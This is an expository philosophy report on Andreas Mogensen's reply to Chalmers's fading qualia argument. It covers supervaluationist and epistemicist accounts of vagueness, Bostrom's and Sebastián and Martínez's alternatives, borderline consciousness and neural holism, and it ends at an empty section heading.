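# Mogensen's reply to the fading qualia argument

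## The argument to be answered: replacing a brain neuron by neuron

The fading qualia argument is a thought experiment that David Chalmers put forward in the mid-1990s to show that the material of a brain makes no difference to whether its owner is conscious. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025) explains how someone can reject it if they hold a biological theory of consciousness, on which consciousness is essentially activity in living or neural tissue. The paper appeared in the journal Synthese in November 2025, and an earlier version was a March 2024 working paper of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. Mogensen doubts Chalmers's conclusion but thinks this is the best argument for it, and he claims to have found important weaknesses in the argument.

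In this report, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. Qualia are the felt qualities of those experiences, such as how red looks or how a roar sounds. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers defines qualia only as whatever characterizes a state according to what it is like to be in it, and he leaves open whether they are nothing more than what an experience represents.

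### What the principle claims

Chalmers wants to establish a principle about which physical systems have which experiences. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) describes a system's functional organization as its abstract pattern of cause and effect. To specify this organization, you list the system's parts, the possible states of each part, the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the parts, and the rules that determine the outputs. The specification leaves out what the parts are made of.

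One brain has many functional organizations, depending on how finely you divide it. If each hemisphere counts as a single part, the brain has a two-part organization that a very simple device could share. Chalmers therefore requires a grain fine enough to determine everything the system can do, and he uses individual neurons as his working example. Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share their organization at that grain and are in corresponding states at the same time. The second condition is needed because a sleeping twin might share your organization in a loose sense but would certainly not share your experiences.

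The principle of organizational invariance is that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences as that system. Chalmers states the argument most fully in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where his examples of isomorphs include systems made of silicon chips, the population of China, and beer cans and ping-pong balls.

Many people find that incredible. Ned Block, a philosopher who defends a biological view, had imagined the people of a whole nation playing the parts of neurons and passing signals by radio, and he thought it absurd that the nation would have experiences of its own. Chalmers answers that it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons give rise to experience, yet they do. Since intuition alone can't settle the dispute, he offers the replacement argument. He describes it as an argument about plausibility. An opponent can still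 deny the principle, but she has to accept something less plausible than she expected.

The principle is also weaker than the slogan "any material will do" in two respects, both of which Mogensen (2024) notes in the working paper, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. One is that the principle is conditional. It says that if a system is a functional isomorph of a conscious one, it has the same experiences. (The Synthese version keeps only this point, in a note.) Some philosophers suspect that no silicon device could ever do everything a neuron does. If they are right, the principle would be true but have no bearing on silicon. Mogensen takes no side on whether such isomorphs could exist and disputes only the conditional.

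The principle also holds only under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers illustrates the difference with a plate released in a vacuum above a planet's surface. The plate could fly upward without contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it. Similarly, he allows that an unconscious silicon copy of a person is a coherent idea, but argues that the laws of our world rule it out. This leads to the position he calls nonreductive functionalism, which holds that the right functional organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, whether or not experience is something more than that organization. To disagree with him, an opponent has to maintain that a silicon copy would lack experience if anyone could build one in this world, not just that an unconscious copy is conceivable.

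### From Dave to Robot

Chalmers argues by reductio. He assumes that she is right in order to derive something unbelievable. On this assumption, Robot is a functional isomorph of a human being, with silicon chips in place of neurons, and it experiences nothing because silicon is the wrong material.

The human being in the argument is Chalmers himself in his own texts, and Mogensen calls him Dave. He is at a basketball game, among shouting fans, watching players in bright red and yellow uniforms, and his experience is as vivid as anyone's. A second system is exactly like Dave except that a chip has replaced one neuron. The chip has sensors that pick up the electrical and chemical signals the neuron received, and it produces the same outputs the neuron would have. Its internal workings don't matter, and Chalmers allows even a stored table that pairs each input with the correct output. In the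 next system, chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, and because the chips can exchange signals directly, the chemical link between them is no longer needed. Chips replace one more neuron at each step until no biological part has a function. If the glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter, chips replace those as well.

The idea of replacing neurons was already familiar, and Chalmers credits Zenon Pylyshyn and others with versions from the early 1980s. He adds a systematic argument about the systems between Dave and Robot. Each is a functional isomorph of Dave, so it cheers at the same moments as Dave and says the same things about the uniforms. Dave is conscious and Robot, by assumption, is not, so Chalmers asks what it is like to be the systems in between.

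Chalmers sees two ways experience could disappear during the replacement. It could go from vivid to absent in a single step, which he calls suddenly disappearing qualia, or dim over many steps before disappearing, which he calls fading qualia. He argues that neither is credible.

### The case against a sudden loss

If qualia disappear suddenly, then two neighbouring systems in the sequence differ by only one neuron, yet one experiences the whole noisy, colourful game and the other experiences nothing. Chalmers objects that this would require "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature" unlike any found elsewhere. The location of the break would also be arbitrary, with no reason for it to come at 50 per cent neurons rather than 25. The sequence could even be divided into smaller steps, with each neuron replaced a few molecules at a time, and then swapping a few molecules would eliminate an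 entire field of experience.

An obvious objection is that in some physical systems a tiny change in one quantity produces an enormous change in another. Chalmers replies that the dependence in such systems is steep but continuous. The second quantity passes through every value in between, so a consciousness that behaved this way would be fading, however quickly. He adds that in all known fundamental laws one magnitude varies continuously with another, and that no combination of continuous laws yields a jump.

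In the 1995 paper, Chalmers also argues that we could make someone's experience blink on and off at will by switching back and forth between a single neuron and its chip. Mogensen is unimpressed. Some psychologists have evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames, and if so, we don't notice the gaps between them because we have no experience during them. Blinking by itself may therefore be nothing strange. That leaves the arbitrary break in the laws as the main objection, and Chalmers admits that he cannot disprove such a break, though he thinks it very unlikely.

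### The case against fading

The other possibility is that experience fades gradually along the sequence. Joe is about halfway along, partly neurons and partly silicon, and his experience has faded a good deal without disappearing. Where Dave sees bright red and yellow, Joe perhaps sees tepid pink and murky brown. Some shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe. Joe hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and when Dave has a throbbing headache, Joe feels a slight twinge.

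Joe nonetheless says that the uniforms are dazzling and complains about the noise. He is not lying. If believing something is a matter of being in a state with the right causes and effects, he sincerely believes that his experience is vivid. But he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing, and nothing he could do, including paying closer attention, would reveal the mistake to him. Noticing is something the brain does, and his brain goes through the same steps as Dave's. Dave notices no mismatch between his words and his experience because there is none, so Joe notices none either.

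Chalmers argues against this by generalizing from experience, not by claiming that it is contradictory. In every case we know of, "conscious beings are generally capable of forming accurate judgments about their experience", as long as they are not distracted or irrational. Joe is neither distracted nor irrational. He reasons as well as Dave does, and by any functional test he is not malfunctioning (Block disputes whether that is the right test). Accepting Joe's case means accepting that a healthy mind's conscious experience can differ greatly from what it judges that experience to be, and we have no evidence that this can happen.

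Robot also describes a dazzling game, but Robot's case is different. If the biological theorist is right, Robot's claims to be conscious are false. Chalmers is prepared to tolerate that, because without conscious experience there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong. The problem with Joe arises only if there is a subject who is both conscious and mistaken, and much of Mogensen's reply depends on this point.

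Experience does fade in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but the person's abilities fade with it, and he does not go on insisting that he is wide awake. Some blind patients also deny that they are blind. Chalmers sets them aside because, he argues, their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe would seem perfectly sensible to anyone who talked to him.

John Searle, another defender of the biological view, had proposed a way for the patient to keep true beliefs. In his version, the patient realizes as the chips go in that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. He is right about his experience but has lost control of his behaviour. Chalmers answers that the system has no room for these new thoughts. Horror and amazement would have to show up in some process in Joe, and every process in Joe matches one in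 Dave, who is enjoying the game. Joe's remaining neurons are doing just what the same neurons do in Dave's head, and Searle would hardly want to say that the silicon is having the horrified thoughts. This seems a strong answer to Searle, and it leaves anyone who wants to defend fading qualia with a Joe who is mistaken about his own experience.

Chalmers concludes that experience neither fades nor vanishes along the sequence, so Joe's and Robot's experiences are as rich as Dave's. He therefore rejects the assumption that silicon cannot support experience. The same reasoning extends to stranger isomorphs, made by slowing the silicon system down, spreading it over many square miles, and replacing its chips with people one at a time.

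The fading qualia argument does not imply that everything that behaves like Dave is conscious. Chalmers gives two reasons why it does not extend to a machine described by Block, which produces human-like behaviour by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. First, a system that matches Dave only in behaviour need not make Dave's judgments, so the systems halfway between Dave and the machine need not be deceived about anything. Second, there is no evident way to get from a brain to a table in tiny steps while keeping the behaviour intact, and a sudden loss of experience would be much less surprising across a large step.

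### Why it is not an argument about heaps

An argument that reaches a startling conclusion through a long series of tiny changes resembles an old fallacy called the sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so a single grain is a heap. The parallel argument about minds would be that Dave is conscious, and replacing one neuron in a conscious system always leaves it conscious, so Robot is conscious.

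Chalmers denies that he argues in this way, and Mogensen agrees that Chalmers's argument lacks the premise about replacing one neuron. Chalmers grants, at least for the sake of argument, that consciousness might dwindle by degrees, in which case a single replacement could extinguish its last trace. He rules out a single replacement that takes a system from vividly experiencing a basketball game to experiencing nothing. He rejects the dim cases in between because Joe would be massively wrong about himself, an objection that doesn't apply to a small heap.

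The disclaimer is fair within limits, but Chalmers has in mind a continuum of dimmer and dimmer experiences, each of which somebody definitely has. The usual problem with heaps is that for some piles of sand, there seems to be no fact about whether they are heaps. Chalmers's two options do not obviously cover a sequence with cases like that, and Mogensen's main reply starts from this point.

### The companion argument, and what a reply has to do

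Chalmers has a second argument, about dancing qualia, directed mainly at isomorphs that are conscious but have different experiences, such as blue where Dave has red. Suppose a silicon circuit were installed beside part of Dave's brain, with a switch between the two. If the material affected which colour he experienced, flipping the switch could change his experience from red to blue and back while he looked straight at an apple, without his noticing. In the 1990s Chalmers thought this argument was more powerful than the fading one even against isomorphs with no experience at all, but by 2010 he thought the fading argument was stronger. Mogensen concentrates on the fading argument partly for that reason. He also does so because Chalmers's use of the dancing argument against unconscious isomorphs serves to rule out fading qualia, and Mogensen's reply does not require qualia to fade.

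The biological theorist must therefore explain the whole sequence, from Dave, who is vividly conscious, to Robot, who is not conscious at all. If her account includes a sudden loss of consciousness, she must explain why it is neither arbitrary nor a break in the laws of nature. Her account also cannot include a conscious, rational subject who is baffled or badly mistaken about his own experience.

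## Two ways to answer it: a vague boundary or a hidden sharp one

Mogensen offers the biological theorist two accounts of what happens between Dave and Robot. Both identify Dave's experience with a pattern of activity in his brain, but they rest on different theories of vagueness. If vagueness can make a sentence neither true nor false, she can say there is no fact about whether some systems in the middle of the sequence are conscious. If vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, she has to accept that consciousness ends with the replacement of one particular neuron. Mogensen argues that this is less strange than Chalmers makes it seem.

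### The same pattern in a different material

The biological theorist can identify Dave's vivid experience of the basketball game, E, with a particular pattern of brain activity, N, much as chemists identify water with the liquid form of H₂O. On this view, the same pattern of signals in something other than a brain would not be E, just as another clear, drinkable liquid would not be water. Mogensen takes N to span the brain and bind distant groups of neurons into one coherent representation, an assumption that needs its own defence. He borrows this picture from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, though Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the same architecture would lack consciousness.

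The theorist adds that any experience definitely different from E is a definitely different brain-wide pattern. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern of signals stays the same, because every system in the sequence is a functional isomorph of Dave. So no system comes to have a different pattern or a different experience. But it becomes less and less clear that the pattern is still brain activity. "Brain activity" is vague, and nothing seems to settle exactly how much of the active matter has to be neural.

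Early systems in the sequence therefore definitely have E. Systems in the middle definitely have no experience other than E, but it is indeterminate whether they have E, so it is indeterminate whether they experience anything at all. Late systems definitely experience nothing, and the uniforms do not look tepid pink at any stage.

Mogensen compares the case to a bronze statue of Aristotle. Admirers replace tiny parts of it with gold, without changing its shape, until no bronze is left. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze there, and so whether there is a bronze of Aristotle, but the statue never becomes a bronze of some other philosopher. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living matter of some kind, rather than neurons in particular, can reason the same way, since "living" is vague too.

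### A hundred systems and twenty sharpenings

The usual theory of truth-value gaps is supervaluationism. A sharpening of a vague expression is a permissible way of making it exact. For example, one sharpening of "brain activity" counts activity as brain activity only if at least half of the working parts are neurons. In a borderline case, a vague expression applies on some sharpenings but not others. Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

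This example uses invented numbers and is not Mogensen's. Suppose Dave's brain has only 99 neurons, so the sequence runs from X1 (Dave) to X100 (Robot). There are 20 permissible sharpenings of "brain activity", all with equal weight. On the strictest, brain activity ends after X41; on the next, after X42; and so on to the most generous, on which it ends after X60. Because E is N, a system has E on a given sharpening exactly when its activity counts as brain activity on that sharpening. Let Joe be X51.

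| Sentence | Sharpenings on which it is true | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| X41 has E | 20 of 20 | true |
| X42 has E | 19 of 20 | neither |
| X51 (Joe) has E | 10 of 20 | neither |
| X60 has E | 1 of 20 | neither |
| X61 has E | 0 of 20 | false |
| X51 has E and X52 does not | 1 of 20 | neither |
| There is some last system with E | 20 of 20 | true |

Qualia disappear suddenly at a particular place only if some sentence of the form "Xi has E and Xi+1 does not" is true. None is true, because each holds on at most one sharpening rather than all of them. Qualia fade only if some system has a dimmer experience than Dave's, but on every sharpening each system has either E in full or no experience.

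Some supervaluationists also allow a sentence to be more or less true, depending on the share of sharpenings on which it is true. "X42 has E" is then 95 per cent true and "X60 has E" only 5 per cent true. Mogensen can therefore say that consciousness degrades gradually in one sense, although nothing the systems see gets dimmer. "Xi does not have E" first becomes fully true at X61, which is completely unconscious.

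The example is simpler than the real case. It draws an exact line between X41, which definitely has E, and X42, which does not definitely have it, but words like "definitely" seem to be vague too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, critics argue that supervaluationists who admit this can no longer equate truth with truth on every sharpening, though some supervaluationists disagree. This is a problem for supervaluationism in general, and it doesn't obviously help Chalmers. Even if there were an exact line after X41, crossing it would only reduce the number of sharpenings on which the system has E from 20 to 19.

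### What Joe gets wrong

Joe still says that the uniforms are dazzling, and if asked, he might say that he is definitely conscious. His remark about the uniforms is not a problem. On the ten sharpenings where he is conscious, he has E, so his description of his experience is as accurate as Dave's. On the other ten he experiences nothing, so, like Robot, he is not a deceived subject. The sentence "some conscious system is badly mistaken about what its experience is like" is therefore false on every sharpening.

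Joe's claim to be definitely conscious, however, is false. Mogensen doesn't think this should worry anyone. Chalmers accepts a similar mistake in Robot because Robot isn't conscious, and Joe isn't definitely conscious either. Chalmers also generalizes his rule about self-knowledge from observed cases, and we have no uncontroversial examples of indeterminate consciousness.

On ten sharpenings, Joe is conscious and still wrong to call himself definitely conscious, and a critic could object to this. But his mistake is about whether the word "conscious" applies to him on every permissible way of making it exact. This is much less disturbing than mistaking a murky brown for a dazzling red, and many people could make the same mistake about being tall.

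### Why the last system worries people

It is harder to accept that "there is some last system with E" counts as true, which it does because every sharpening has a last system, though each has a different one. Mogensen concedes this in a note. The sentence seems to imply the sharp boundary that a theory of truth-value gaps was supposed to avoid, and we normally expect that if there is a last system, some particular system is the last one.

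According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require it to be true of some particular system that it is the last, and this is not true of any system. Some add that vagueness is only a feature of how we represent the world. Others accept the oddity because they think the theory does better overall than its rivals.

A sharp boundary with no fact about where it lies seems easier to accept for heaps of sand than for consciousness. However we make "brain activity" exact, a system with a full, noisy, colourful experience ends up next to a system with none. Someone who shares Chalmers's sense that this is absurd may not be much reassured that there is no fact about where the change happens.

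She could try a different theory of degrees of truth. In many-valued logic, a sentence joined by "and" is usually only as true as its less true half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness. With the same numbers, "X51 has E and X52 does not" would then be half true. The claim that there is some last system with E would also be half true, since a "there is some" sentence is usually taken to be as true as its truest instance, so she would not have to assert it. But "Joe has E and Joe does not have E" would be half true as well, and a half-true contradiction is hardly easier to accept. Mogensen instead argues that a sudden loss would be acceptable.

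### If the boundary is sharp but hidden

Epistemicism is the theory that vague words have exact boundaries which we cannot know. On this view, there is a last day on which a person is a child, and to call the boundary vague is only to say that we can't find it. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, explains our ignorance by the need for a margin of error. If you judged that someone was a child on the last day of her childhood, you could easily have made the same judgment a day later, when it would have been false. Your judgment would therefore be right by luck and would not count as knowledge. Williamson adds that where the boundary lies depends on how a great many speakers use the word, and he compares its location to the weather in the distant future.

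Many philosophers find it unbelievable that rough everyday words could have such sharp boundaries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemicists answer that speakers don't have to choose a boundary, because some boundaries may be more natural to refer to than others.

An epistemicist will say that one of the 20 cut-offs in the example is the real one. If it comes after X51, Joe has Dave's experience in full and X52 has none. Chalmers would certainly call this suddenly disappearing qualia. Mogensen agrees but doesn't think it counts against the view. Anyone who believes that experience requires a brain, and that a single neuron can make the difference to whether something is a brain, should expect vivid experience to end at that neuron. They don't need to suppose that it had already become muted. Epistemicism may even let them drop the assumption that "conscious" is a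 vague word.

To make this easier to believe, Mogensen imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" in pencil, over and over down a page, pressing more and more lightly until the pencil leaves no sentence. The writing gets fainter, but every sentence on the page describes the socks as equally bright. In philosophers' terms, the vehicle (the written sentence) degrades gradually, while the content (what the sentence represents) stays the same until there is no vehicle left. We don't find it mysterious that the last, barely visible sentence describes bright yellow socks and the next attempt describes nothing.

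Experiences also represent things, and we have to distinguish their own properties from the properties they represent. When Dave sees a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, his experience is presumably neither yellow nor triangular. Mogensen suggests that the replacement sequence could be like the page of sentences. Joe's experience would degrade as a vehicle, but it would still represent the same red and yellow uniforms as Dave's, just as bright, until a further replacement left no vehicle and therefore no content.

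Joe would be unable to notice the degradation, and Mogensen has to show that this is not the baffling failure Chalmers objected to. He appeals to an observation that goes back to G. E. Moore in 1903. If you try to attend to your experience of the blue sky, you end up attending to the blue of the sky. Some philosophers conclude that we can never be directly aware of any feature of an experience apart from what it represents. Mogensen needs only weak transparency, the claim that such awareness is rare or difficult. To be thoroughly out of touch with his experience, Joe would have to be wrong about what it represents, and he isn't. If his experience differs from Dave's in some other way, the difference is of a kind people ordinarily miss.

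### Does a degraded experience with the same content make sense?

It is easy to understand how a pencilled sentence can degrade without changing its content. The vehicle is a line of graphite, and we can see how dark the line is without reading the sentence. It is less clear what corresponds to the graphite in Joe's case. The Mogensen working paper describes what degrades simply as the vehicle. The Synthese text adds that the vehicle is the conscious experience itself.

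Suppose the degradation is something Joe feels, so that his experience as a whole is fainter even though it presents the uniforms as just as bright. It is hard to imagine what that would be like. Some philosophers would have to deny that it is possible, because they think that what an experience is like consists entirely in what it represents. Mogensen attributes this view to Chalmers's later work. If it is possible, weak transparency only partly explains how Joe could fail to notice it. We may easily miss a subtle feature of our experience, but it would be surprising to miss that most of it had gone.

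It is safer to suppose that nothing Joe feels degrades. His experience is degraded only in that less and less of what realizes it is neural, and being Joe feels exactly like being Dave. Joe then has no change to notice, so the theorist hardly needs weak transparency. But on this view a completely vivid experience ends in one step, and the theorist has only the comparison with the pencil to make that acceptable.

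I think it helps with only one of Chalmers's two complaints about sudden loss.

His complaint about the laws of nature is now much weaker. No law breaks when a line of pencil writing becomes too faint to be a sentence, and if E simply is N, no separate law connects them, so none can break when N ends.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. On Williamson's account, the boundary of "brain activity" depends on how people use the words. If English speakers had used the phrase slightly more broadly, it would have picked out a property that a few more systems in the sequence have, but their usage surely doesn't affect whether X52 feels anything. The theorist therefore has to hold that, among many nearly identical properties, one is experience and its neighbours are not. She could say that one boundary is more natural than the rest, but she would have to explain why, since every step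 in the sequence is the same size. Nobody asks for such an explanation in the pencil case, because little depends on exactly when the marks stop being a sentence.

### Less experience, or a sudden collapse

Two earlier replies to Chalmers also try to get from Dave to Robot without a Joe who is mistaken about his own experience. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, proposes that the amount of experience could fall while its quality stays the same. He imagines a computer whose program produces a conscious mind, and then makes its components less and less reliable, so that a logic gate might give the correct output only 99 per cent of the time. Now and then, by luck, every component gives the right output throughout a run. In such a run, the machine is surely running the program if its components are almost perfectly reliable, and surely isn't if their outputs are pure chance. Bostrom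 finds it implausible that a vivid mind vanishes at some exact level of unreliability, so he concludes that there can be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 0.85 of one.

Bostrom explains what "less" means here by comparing two people with the same pain to one person with that pain. There is less pain in the second case, though it hurts that person just as much. A drop from one unit of pain to 0.3 would be the same kind of reduction. If Joe's experience faded like this, its quality would stay the same, so he would not be failing to notice a change in quality. He claims only to have undermined the argument for organizational invariance, and he allows that the principle may be true for other reasons.

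Mogensen distinguishes a decrease in the quantity of experience from his own view that "Joe is conscious" may be less true than "Dave is conscious". In his working paper, he points out that "someone is in pain" presumably does not become truer when a second person is in pain. He also objects that Bostrom hasn't said how the sequence ends. If every decrease in quantity preserves the quality of the experience, Robot is conscious. If the quality survives until the final step, the qualia then disappear suddenly, which Bostrom does not defend.

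Bostrom has a fair answer to the second objection. If the quantity has already fallen to a thousandth of an experience, the final step removes only that thousandth. The quantity has then passed through every value, which satisfies Chalmers's continuity requirement. A more serious difficulty is that Bostrom's argument for fractions depends on how reliably a machine runs a program. Dave, Joe and Robot all run it equally reliably, so the biological theorist would need a separate reason to think that replacing neurons reduces the quantity of experience.

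Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, defend a sudden loss of qualia by appealing to the mathematics of systems that change over time. In some of these systems, a tiny change in one quantity removes a state the system could otherwise have stayed in. This is called a bifurcation. The Transmitter's *the missing half of the neurodynamical systems theory* gives the example of a neuron receiving a slowly increasing electric current. The neuron's voltage rises gradually until the current passes a threshold, and then the neuron abruptly starts firing at regular intervals.

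Sebastián and Martínez let H stand for the vividness of a person's experience and L for the number of active neurons, on a scale that allows negative values. They suppose that vividness changes over time according to the equation

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at H = 0 and wherever H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. The larger of these positive values is stable, meaning that H returns to it after a small disturbance. It is 1 when L = 0, about 0.85 when L = −0.2, and about 0.71 when L = −1/4. If L falls any further, the number under the square root becomes negative, and no positive value remains where vividness could settle. A minute loss of neurons therefore makes the stable level of vividness drop from about 0.71 to zero.

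Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to believe that vividness obeys an equation like this. He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it falls, and that without further assumptions we can't say whether it falls quickly or slowly. Whether a value of H is stable does change abruptly, but stability is arguably not a magnitude, so the example does not conflict with what Chalmers said about magnitudes. Consciousness also couldn't depend on H being stable, because a person with any vividness above zero is conscious, whether or not that value is stable.

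Mogensen's point about the continuous fall is weaker than it looks. Chalmers's sequence consists of separate systems, and if each has had time to settle, two neighbours can differ by 0.71 with no system in between. Only a brain changing from one state to the other would pass through the dim values. But his demand for a positive reason is hard to meet. A neuron starts firing at a threshold because of its electrical behaviour, and a chip that replaced it would have to reproduce the effects of that threshold. All such behaviour stays the same from Dave to Robot. Sebastián and Martínez would need something whose stability depends on how much of the system is neural, even though its functional organization never changes. Mogensen cannot see what that could be.

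## The two assumptions: borderline consciousness and holism

Mogensen's first account requires borderline cases of consciousness, because on that account there is no fact about whether the systems in the middle of the sequence experience anything. His second account, with its hidden boundary, may not require them. Both accounts also assume that the chips can't remove Dave's experience piece by piece, for instance by taking away his sight and leaving his hearing.

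### Is consciousness ever a borderline matter?

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, John Searle, Colin McGinn and Michael Tye, have the intuition that a system either is conscious or isn't. Consciousness is commonly compared to a light. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Tye's 2021 book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* points out, even a very dim light is still on. If you try to imagine a borderline case of consciousness, you seem to end up imagining a faint experience, which is a definite case of consciousness.

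Schwitzgebel (2021), in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, replies that this test is unfair. To imagine what a state is like, you have to imagine something it is definitely like, and there is nothing a borderline case is definitely like. We would therefore fail to imagine borderline cases even if many existed.

In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon (2016) argues for the intuition instead of relying on it, after finding serious faults in an earlier argument by Michael Antony. His first premise, which applies to vague words in general, is that whenever something is a borderline case of a word, some description of it would show a fully competent speaker why. For example, a man who is five feet ten is borderline tall in a room of ordinary European men, and stating his height explains why, while calling him "borderline tall" does not.

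The second premise is that zombies are conceivable, where a zombie has no experience but is physically identical to a conscious creature. Simon takes this to mean that no physical description, even combined with all the rules for using our words, lets us work out that a system is not definitely a zombie. But a physical description that explained why a system was borderline conscious would let us work this out, since a borderline case is not definitely unconscious. So no physical description can explain why a system is borderline conscious. He argues that descriptions in terms of experience can't explain it either, because they either just state that the case is borderline or depend on some other word whose borderline cases need the same explanation. He concludes that "conscious" has no borderline cases.

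If this is right, the fact that half of Joe's working parts are neurons can't make him borderline conscious. The biological theorist can answer by returning to the example of water. Simon allows that a mixture of three parts water and one part lookalike liquid may be a borderline case of water, and that reasonable speakers may not realize this if they are wrong about how "water" gets its reference. If "conscious" refers to a kind of brain activity, Joe could be a borderline case even though nobody could work this out from the word's meaning. Simon thinks the two words differ because the rules for using "water" connect it to physical descriptions, while hardly any rules for using "conscious" do so. But the more unusual "conscious" is, the less reason we have to expect its borderline cases to be as easy to explain as those of "tall".

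Mogensen says only that there are few of these arguments and that they face significant challenges, citing Hall's 2023 article *Is consciousness vague?*. His own case for borderline consciousness starts from evolution. Human beings descend from single-celled organisms through billions of years of small changes, and he finds it incredible that a sharp line separates the conscious creatures in this history from the unconscious ones. Someone who rejects both the sharp line and borderline cases has to say that either everything is conscious or nothing is.

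This is a good argument for borderline cases among simple animals, but it gives less support to a case like Joe's. Someone who believes in a sharp line can make it less abrupt by supposing that the first conscious animals had only a trace of experience, much as Chalmers allows that one replacement might extinguish a last trace. An early worm might then be a borderline case between no experience and very little. In Joe's case, there would be no fact about whether he has no experience at all or experiences a noisy basketball game in full colour, and evolution gives us no precedent for that.

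Mogensen also argues that insisting consciousness has no borderline cases comes close to begging the question. If consciousness is a form of brain activity, it should have borderline cases because brain activity does, so ruling them out from the start nearly rules out the biological theory too. He adds that almost every mainstream theory of the physical basis of consciousness also implies borderline cases. For instance, Peter Carruthers identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of information throughout a mind, and he argues that there may be no fact about whether a given animal's mind is built that way.

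The charge is fair against someone who has only the intuition about the light, but less fair against Simon, who agrees that leading theories of consciousness use vague terms and concludes that they are at best approximately correct. If his argument for sharpness worked, it would be evidence against those theories, including the biological ones.

Dualists have another way to resist the charge. They believe that experience is over and above the physical, and that basic laws of nature connect the two. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) describes biological dualism, a view on which these laws connect experience to biological states. A word like "brain" or "living" would then have to appear in a basic law. If the word stayed vague, the laws of nature would not settle whether Joe experiences anything, and we know of no basic law with a gap like that. If the law instead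 specified an exact share of neurons, it would contain the kind of arbitrary break that Chalmers complained about. Saad makes a related point, which isn't about vagueness, in his blog post *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. He says that dualists should expect the basic laws of experience to be elegant, and that laws that operated on messy biological details would not be.

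This gives dualists a reason to insist on sharpness beyond the intuition itself. But the reason doesn't apply for someone who thinks that E is N, because on that view no law has to connect them. Chalmers meant the fading qualia argument to work whether or not experience is something more than the physical, and it would no longer do so if he had to assume dualism to answer Mogensen. The appeal to vagueness therefore works much better for a theorist who identifies experience with brain activity than for a biological dualist.

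### Replacing the visual neurons first

So far, the order in which chips replace neurons has not mattered. Now suppose the chips first replace all the neurons that encode visual information, and no others. Joe is the system at the end of this stage. He still has all the neurons with which he hears the crowd and feels his headache.

It seems that a biological theorist must say Joe hears and feels just what Dave does but has no visual experience. At some stage it may have been indeterminate whether he still had any, but once the last visual neuron is gone, his visual experience is surely gone too. Searle and Susan Schneider have both described replacement cases like this.

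If that is what happens, Chalmers's argument is no weaker. Joe is definitely conscious, because he hears the crowd, yet he sincerely reports dazzling uniforms and, like the earlier Joe, cannot discover his mistake. He is conscious, rational and badly mistaken, and the biological theorist has to avoid allowing for such a subject.

Mogensen therefore has to deny that Joe loses only his visual experience. He points out that he has in effect already denied it by claiming that no system in the sequence has an experience different from Dave's. But he accepts that readers may not have had this case in mind, and that it may make them doubt that claim.

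### From experience to the brain

His defence begins with a view called phenomenal holism. At any moment, Dave has one overall experience that includes seeing the uniforms, hearing the roar and everything else he is experiencing. Philosophers call this his total phenomenal state. According to phenomenal holism, each part is conscious only because it belongs to such a whole. The opposing view, atomism, is that the parts are conscious in their own right and the whole is built out of them.

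Mogensen's version of holism is weaker than some others. Tim Bayne, a leading defender of holism, says that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of that particular whole. Mogensen reads this as implying that the same headache couldn't continue while the rest of a person's experience changed. He prefers to say that the headache can continue, as long as it belongs to some total experience at each moment. He compares it to a sound wave that passes from air into water. The wave continues, but at every moment it exists only as a disturbance in the air or water it is passing through.

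What Mogensen needs is a claim about the brain, which he calls neural holism. The parts of a brain-wide pattern that encode particular experiences, such as hearing the roar, do not produce any experience by themselves. They do so only as parts of an integrated, brain-wide pattern of brain activity such as N. He derives this from phenomenal holism by adding two identities that a biological theorist would naturally accept:

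1. Each part of a total experience is conscious only because there is a total experience to which it belongs (phenomenal holism).
2. A total experience is a brain-wide pattern of brain activity of the integrated kind just described.
3. The parts of the experience are the parts of that pattern that encode the different aspects of what it represents.
4. So each of those parts of the pattern is conscious only because there is a brain-wide pattern of brain activity, of that kind, to which it belongs (neural holism).

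Joe's auditory neurons are intact and fire exactly as Dave's do, but according to neural holism that is not enough for him to hear anything. If the whole pattern in his head still counts as brain activity, he has Dave's entire experience, including the visual part. If it doesn't count, he has no experience at all, and if it is indeterminate whether it counts, it is indeterminate whether he hears the roar. So there is no case in which he definitely hears the game without seeing it.

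This may seem to imply that people with cortical blindness, who lose their sight through damage to the visual part of the brain, also stop hearing, which nobody believes. Mogensen replies that their remaining neurons still take part in a brain-wide pattern that consists entirely of brain activity and represents the world without visual information. Joe's auditory neurons belong to a combination of neurons and silicon that also represents visual information, which the silicon supplies. The silicon makes it doubtful whether Joe's overall pattern is biological, a doubt that doesn't arise for the blind person.

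### What holism costs the biological theorist

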